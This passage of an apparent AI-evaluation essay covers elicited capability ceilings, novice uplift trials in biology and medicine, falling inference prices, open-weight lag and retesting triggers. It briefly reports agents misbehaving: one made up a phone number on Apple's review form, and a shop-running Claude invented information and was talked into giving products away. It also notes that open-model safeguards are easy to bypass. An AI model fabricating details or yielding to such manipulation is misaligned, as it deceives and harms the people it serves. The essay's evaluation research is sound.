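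The $36 also excludes the cost of the skilled people who designed the experiment. But it is tiny compared with what cybercriminals can earn. Wei and colleagues give an estimate of over a billion dollars a year for ransomware alone. A bound is therefore unsafe if it assumes that criminals will use an agent exactly as they found it.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much an attacker can improve a model's performance, but their models and tasks differed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent and tested it on much harder tasks. Wei and colleagues used a weaker model on easy tasks, where a few more attempts could make up for many mistakes.

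Later work also finds that the benefit of spending more depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and counted a run as a failure if it had spent more than $0.80 before succeeding. Success rose with the budget, but much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score hardly depended on the budget, but its original runs had a low spending limit, so a larger budget might still help. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive tasks, in which the agent investigates security incidents.

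Open models have also improved since 2025, as GLM-5.2's result on The Last Ones shows. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But gpt-oss's failure on those networks in 2025 is now weak evidence about what an attacker could do with the best open model.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's measured maximum may be far above what an unskilled person achieves with it, especially when the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols.

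The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that the models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. They estimate that, at the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

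After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, a modest gain is likely but not certain, and a fivefold gain is very unlikely for these users and models. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into more completed tasks.

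The participants found it hard to get good help. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a novice may not notice such errors. Forty percent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Using the models more may not have helped, since people who did so performed no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

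Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models and users have changed since 2025, and someone could add tools that make a model easier to use in a laboratory. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### When people lose the model's answer

People in the study by Bean and colleagues only had to type and read, so physical work can't explain its results. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible causes and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and others used whatever they would normally use at home.

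Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. When choosing what to do, the models scored 56.3% alone, while people using them scored below 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The conversations show where people lost the right answer. A relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of them, depending on the model. When none came up, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People then had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, only about a third of which were correct, and many left a correct one out of their final answer.

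The researchers also replaced the participants with models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model told to act like a novice will make a novice's mistakes.

The study used models that are now old, and its participants had no special motive to succeed. People with some training can gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew which symptoms mattered and could recognise a plausible diagnosis, which may explain the larger gain, but the two trials also used different tasks and models.

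Untrained people can also gain a lot from models when they have plenty of time and the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices several models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with the models was about 3.5 times as high.

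On three of the four tests with scores for human experts, novices using models beat experts working without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists. On most tests, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%.

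Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. The novices could search the web and compare several models, while each model alone answered from a single prompt. Some participants also found the questions online. The result shows that a person with several tools can outscore a model that is weakly tested on its own, but not how much of the gain came from the person's own judgment.

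### Newer trials, and the shift towards experts

Few developers had run comparable trials with people by the middle of 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Participants in groups of 8–10 had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude without safeguards. Groups this small give very uncertain results. If none of eight people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, using the same 95% limit as for repeated runs. The measured uplift ratio would then be infinite, because the control group's success rate of zero is the denominator. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that the model may have made something newly possible.

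They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should also test whether the effect is small enough to ignore, because a small trial can easily miss a dangerous effect. By this standard, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is reassuring about a fivefold gain per task but much less so about a twofold one.

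Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview listed expert red teaming, a trial in which people wrote virology protocols, and a trial in which they planned a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, some of the differences may be due to chance or to who took part. Nobody produced a complete protocol, even though Mythos Preview scored 57% on a virology test where experts scored 22%.

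*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, says that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The review calls for more evaluations with people and for independent risk assessments. Tests with novices can't provide evidence about experts, because experts attempt different tasks.

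### What to add to the maximum for each group

A risk estimate also depends on how many people try, how many of them can get the model and how much it improves their chances. If *N* people try, a share *q* of them has access, and their success rate is *p₁* with the model and *p₀* without it, the expected number of extra successes is

*N* × *q* × (*p₁* − *p₀*)

The following numbers are invented, but the amateurs' rate rises by the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task:

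| Group | People who try | Share with access | Success without the model | Success with the model | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 50% | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.4 |
| Experts | 20 | 50% | 10% | 16% | 0.6 |

In this example, 20 experts add more to the risk than 1,000 amateurs, but 10,000 amateurs would add far more than the experts. The measured maximum can set an upper bound on *p₁* for some groups, but it can't be used to estimate the other numbers.

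For amateurs, evaluators most need trials with real beginners and evidence about whether safeguards stop them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. However, the study used 2025 models, and safeguards can differ even between versions of the same model. For example, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking. Evaluators can therefore infer little from a Mythos 5 score about what a Fable 5 user could do in those fields.

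To assess the risk from criminal groups, evaluators need to know how much a successful attack costs and how many attempts a target allows, and they should leave a margin for the groups' private tools. Evaluators should also test experienced hackers working with the model, because neither the model's score nor the hackers' usual performance shows what the two can do together.

For a state programme, the most useful evidence may come from outside the evaluation. Intelligence reports on what the state can already do would show how much the model adds, and the developer's security determines whether the state can steal the weights and train the model further. Testers without access to secret knowledge should say that their estimate of the model's best performance doesn't cover attackers who have it.

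The open-source community mainly needs to keep testing as methods improve. A developer that plans to publish the weights also needs a larger margin before release, since it can't withdraw them afterwards.

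## Does it predict what ordinary users can do once the tools spread?

In the worked example, the casual user could reach at most 25% in plain chat, while the evaluators reached 60% with a scaffold and a full set of tools. If a company later builds that scaffold into its chat product, the same casual user might reach 60% without learning anything new. The maximum that experts reach today with rare tools and large budgets could therefore also serve as a forecast of what many people will reach later with ordinary products.

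A prediction about ordinary users could mean that they will be able to get a set-up that scores as high as today's maximum, or that they will actually do that well when they use it. There is much more evidence for the first claim. Such a set-up can become available because companies package scaffolds as products, developers train the same methods into later models, prices fall, or open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones.

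### Scaffolds that users don't have to build

In 2024, METR had to write its own software to let GPT-4 run commands and see the results. Customers can now get this from Claude Code or Codex, and METR found no significant difference between those products and its own scaffolds. Much of what evaluators once had to build for software tasks has therefore reached ordinary customers. They don't always get the best version, as the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for Google's and Anthropic's products showed.

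Users may also be able to get a custom scaffold by asking a strong model to build one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models took four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each strong model had 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total. It wrote a scaffold, ran the weaker model in it, studied the mistakes and tried again. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full test, which the strong model had not seen.

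The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91%, and every combination of builder and coding tool produced some gain. Most of the improvement came from shifting work from the weaker model to ordinary code, which sorted the questions by type, worked out parts of the answer by fixed rules and made sure the answer was in the right format. The remaining errors were mostly on questions about deeply nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks, and on guessing people's goals from their actions.

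This worked because the questions followed patterns that a program could exploit and the builder had correct answers to learn from. Someone attempting a new kind of attack may have neither. But for tasks that follow patterns and have checkable answers, models are beginning to provide the programming skill that separated the criminal group from the casual user in the worked example.

### How step-by-step prompting became a standard feature

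In 2022, users had to know about chain-of-thought prompting to benefit from it, and they had to put the worked solutions in the prompt themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of a similar model, R1, in January 2025. Within about three years, users no longer had to ask for a technique that had come from research papers, and anyone could download a model with it built in.

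The trained version also outperforms the original prompt, because reinforcement learning doesn't limit the model to imitating a few examples. The best prompted score of 2022 would have been too low a ceiling for ordinary users in 2025.

This is only one case, and it is easy to remember because the method spread. Developers have a strong reason to build a method into a model's training if it helps with maths and programming, since customers will pay for that, but much less reason if it helps only with a rare or dangerous task.

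### A forecast for January 2026

A forecast from February 2025 makes it possible to test this route on software tasks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well the best models would do by January 2026 with low and with high elicitation. They first fitted a straight line between a model's release date and its Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two chatbots' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between the rating and the benchmark score:

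Elo = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*k* × Elo + *h*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

They measured low elicitation by testing 17 models in one simple scaffold with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and high elicitation by adding the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was large at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold they found (the later list by Guo and colleagues goes up to only 53.6%).

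| Benchmark | Forecast with low elicitation | Forecast with high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The two Cybench forecasts are close together, probably because few people had yet worked on improving those scores.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines and 80.9% with the best scaffold that Guo and colleagues list. The low forecast was about 23 points too low, and the high one was about 6 points too high. The predicted benefit of strong elicitation was 33 points, but the actual benefit for this model was only 4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the recent growth in inference compute.

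This supports the diffusion hypothesis. A score of 62.2% once required the best public scaffold, but nine months later a simple one could easily reach it. The comparison isn't exact, because the two simple scaffolds differed and had different limits. The tasks are also public, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that test questions often leak into training data, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new software bugs.

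### What a $1,000 run might cost in two years

Even if a method is easy to use, few people will use it at $1,000 a run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied how quickly such costs fall. They calculated what it cost to run models on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition maths and SWE-bench Verified between April 2024 and November 2025, using the cheapest token prices available at the time. They then fitted this equation:

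log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the change in price over time for a constant score. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models.

The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31 times a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 times a year for the lowest. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put the overall fall at 13 times a year in September 2026. At these rates, the cost of a $1,000 result would change as follows:

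| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (lowest science scores) | $588 | $346 |
| 5 times (low end of the main range) | $200 | $40 |
| 10 times (high end of the main range) | $100 | $10 |
| 13 times (Epoch AI's estimate) | $77 | $6 |
| 31 times (highest science scores) | $32 | $1 |

Users usually get the lower price by switching to a newer model that reaches the same score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold per year.

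Last year's best result can become affordable even as the price of reaching the newest one rises to a new high. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Redwood Research capped the cost of a task at between a quarter and one thirty-second of what a person would cost, and found that the length of tasks models can complete still grew about as fast as without a cap. It cautions that the long tasks models complete may be unusually cheap ones.

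*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a slower fall in prices. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale based on many benchmarks and estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. At that rate, a $1,000 run would still cost about $360 after two years if it used the same number of tokens. Zhu's price index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although its margin of error allows for a moderate fall or rise.

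The estimates differ partly because Zhu looks at list prices across all models for sale, while Gundlach and colleagues get their highest rates from the models that give the most for the money. An attacker who shops around is closer to the second case, as is anyone else who only wants to reach a certain score cheaply.

Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task, which matters most here, has fallen, but the data could not rule out a fall either. The data use token counts from July or August 2026 for every earlier month, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models in the data behind the estimate of 13 times a year. The range of $10 to $40 is therefore a reasonable projection for a benchmark-like task, but a risk assessment should not depend on it.

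### Four to seven months behind

Open-weight models can spread a capability even if its original developer never makes it cheap or public. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

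The gap has narrowed on hacking tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Both trends can be real, because Epoch AI's index combines many subjects and AISI tested only hacking.

More recent estimates also vary. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, could grow to nine months, citing tighter controls on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model).

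A short lag can still leave a large gap in capability if the frontier is moving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models on preliminary hacking tests. If a lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. That model should then be able to solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network attack. This projection could easily be wrong, because AISI measured the lag on other tasks.

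Reducing the computation needed for training helps other developers catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an example from image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019.

The largest downloadable models need expensive servers, but people can rent these or run a smaller model at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card reached frontier performance within about a year. Once people have the weights, the developer can't control how they use them, and The Decoder notes that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass. For hacking tasks like AISI's, an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability in a closed model may have only four to seven months before people can use something similar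 without restrictions.

### An app published for $25 in tokens

The case for testing an expensive best-case set-up depends on this kind of delay. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what an agent can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and that companies, institutions and governments need time to prepare. Benchmarks are poorly suited to providing early warning, because a task that costs $1,000 per run is too expensive to run hundreds of times.

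Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations to fill the gap. An agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually with real websites, services or customers. People help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as CAPTCHAs. Researchers then read detailed records of the agent's actions rather than relying on one average score.

In their App Store experiment, the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, mostly with its default settings. The team spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the computer and accounts, and did two trial runs. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. This cost $25 in tokens. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent another $975 or so checking whether the decision had arrived. Partway through, without being asked,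 it cut the cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour.

People intervened five times. Four times they dealt with a software crash or with approvals that only a person could give, and once they helped because the agent had forgotten where to find its login details. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The team had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple approved the finished app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot.

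Anyone could have installed the experiment's scaffold and paid for the same model, so the favourable conditions were mainly careful preparation, a generous budget and people ready to help. If the agent didn't keep checking for a reply, each submission would cost $25, so $1,000 would pay for 40. The team warned Apple about possible spam four weeks before publishing the result. Apple's reviews already seemed slower, perhaps because more people were using coding agents, but developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the 2016 peak.

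In another open-world evaluation, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. In a follow-up, the agent reportedly made a profit every week, but staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded it to give all its products away. A capability may therefore be ready for cooperative users well before it is reliable with hostile ones.

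Open-world evaluations are hard to repeat. The internet changes, so an agent that tries the same task a year later may find a published solution. Differences between runs can also be larger than differences between agents. These evaluations are therefore useful for showing that something has become possible, but they are weak evidence of how fast agents are improving.

### Why later users may do better or worse than the old maximum

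Later users may exceed the measured maximum, because evaluators can only test with tools that exist at the time. A later scaffold, model or training method may do much better, as Project Naptime's scaffold did with GPT-4 Turbo.

An elicited score isn't a lower bound on what ordinary users can do either, because access to a tool doesn't give them the skill to use it. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did much worse than the models did alone, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained little measurable benefit. Better products may narrow this gap by prompting users for missing details or automating more of the work, though they can't do the physical work in a laboratory.

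Suppose evaluators measure a score of 60% today, and new tools raise the highest attainable score to 80% in two years. If typical users get half of that maximum, they will score 40%, and a forecast of 60% would be too high for them. The same forecast would be too low for a skilled minority, who might score nearly 80%.

Developers can also deliberately slow the spread by vetting customers, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Cyber, or by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. These restrictions can keep ordinary users well below the model's best performance, at least until an open-weight model catches up.

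Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index. Wide access to a high-scoring model therefore doesn't mean that users can hand it a whole job.

### Checking an old maximum against real users

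The comparisons by Epoch AI, AISI, and Pimpale and colleagues show how long it takes for a later or simpler set-up to match an earlier score. They don't show how well ordinary users do with that set-up, so they test only the claim about availability.

Researchers could test the claim about people by asking ordinary users to attempt the tasks behind an old maximum with current products. The study by Bean and colleagues would be a good place to start. If people using today's products named a relevant condition 90% of the time, nearly as often as the models did alone, the old result would have been a good forecast of what users could do a few years later. If they managed only 40%, little better than the people in the original study, waiting longer might not help, and the obstacle would probably be how people and models communicate.

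Researchers would need a control group without AI, since better websites might also have improved people's performance. They would also need to keep the old tasks private, or write new ones of equal difficulty, so that later models couldn't have learned the answers. Evaluators can prepare now by saving their tasks and recording what each success cost.

The $20,000 C compiler that Claude built for Anthropic in February 2026 would make a simple test of the price forecast. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a comparable compiler should cost $200 to $800 by February 2028. A programmer without Anthropic's experience could then try to build one for that amount.

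### When to test again

Since both the tools and their users change, evaluators need to decide when an old result no longer holds. A fixed date is simple, but some changes should lead to new tests straight away:

| Change | What evaluators should repeat |
|---|---|
| A new scaffold or product does much better on similar tasks | The search for the best set-up |
| The developer adds a tool or lets customers fine-tune the model | Tests that use the new feature |
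| The developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them | Capability tests with fine-tuning |
| A restricted model becomes available to more people | Tests of the safeguards and trials with the new users |
| A successful run becomes affordable for a much larger group | The estimate of how many people might try |

The last change may not require a new capability test. If the model and the best set-up are the same and only the price has fallen, the measured maximum does not change, but more people can reach it.

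Evaluators can estimate when this will happen. If a successful run costs *c₀* today, a wider group could afford *c₁*, and prices fall by a factor of *r* each year, the time in years is

*t* = ln(*c₀* / *c₁*) / ln(*r*)

A group that can pay $50 could afford a run that now costs $1,000 in about 22 months if prices fall fivefold a year, or 16 months if they fall tenfold. At the fastest rate for science questions, 31-fold a year, the wait is about 10 months, and at Zhu's rate it is almost six years. Because the wait is so uncertain, evaluators should check actual prices every few months and not rely on one projected date.

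A team can also avoid repeating the whole evaluation for every new tool. It could first try a new scaffold on its development set and use fresh test tasks only if the scaffold clearly beats the old set-up. Small improvements can add up, so the team should compare each new scaffold with both the previous scaffold and the one used in the original evaluation.

A developer that withdraws a closed model can usually stop testing it, unless someone has stolen the weights. Published weights stay in circulation, and a new scaffold can make an old model more dangerous years after its release. Evaluators should keep testing an open-weight model until newer models that are just as easy to get can do everything it can.
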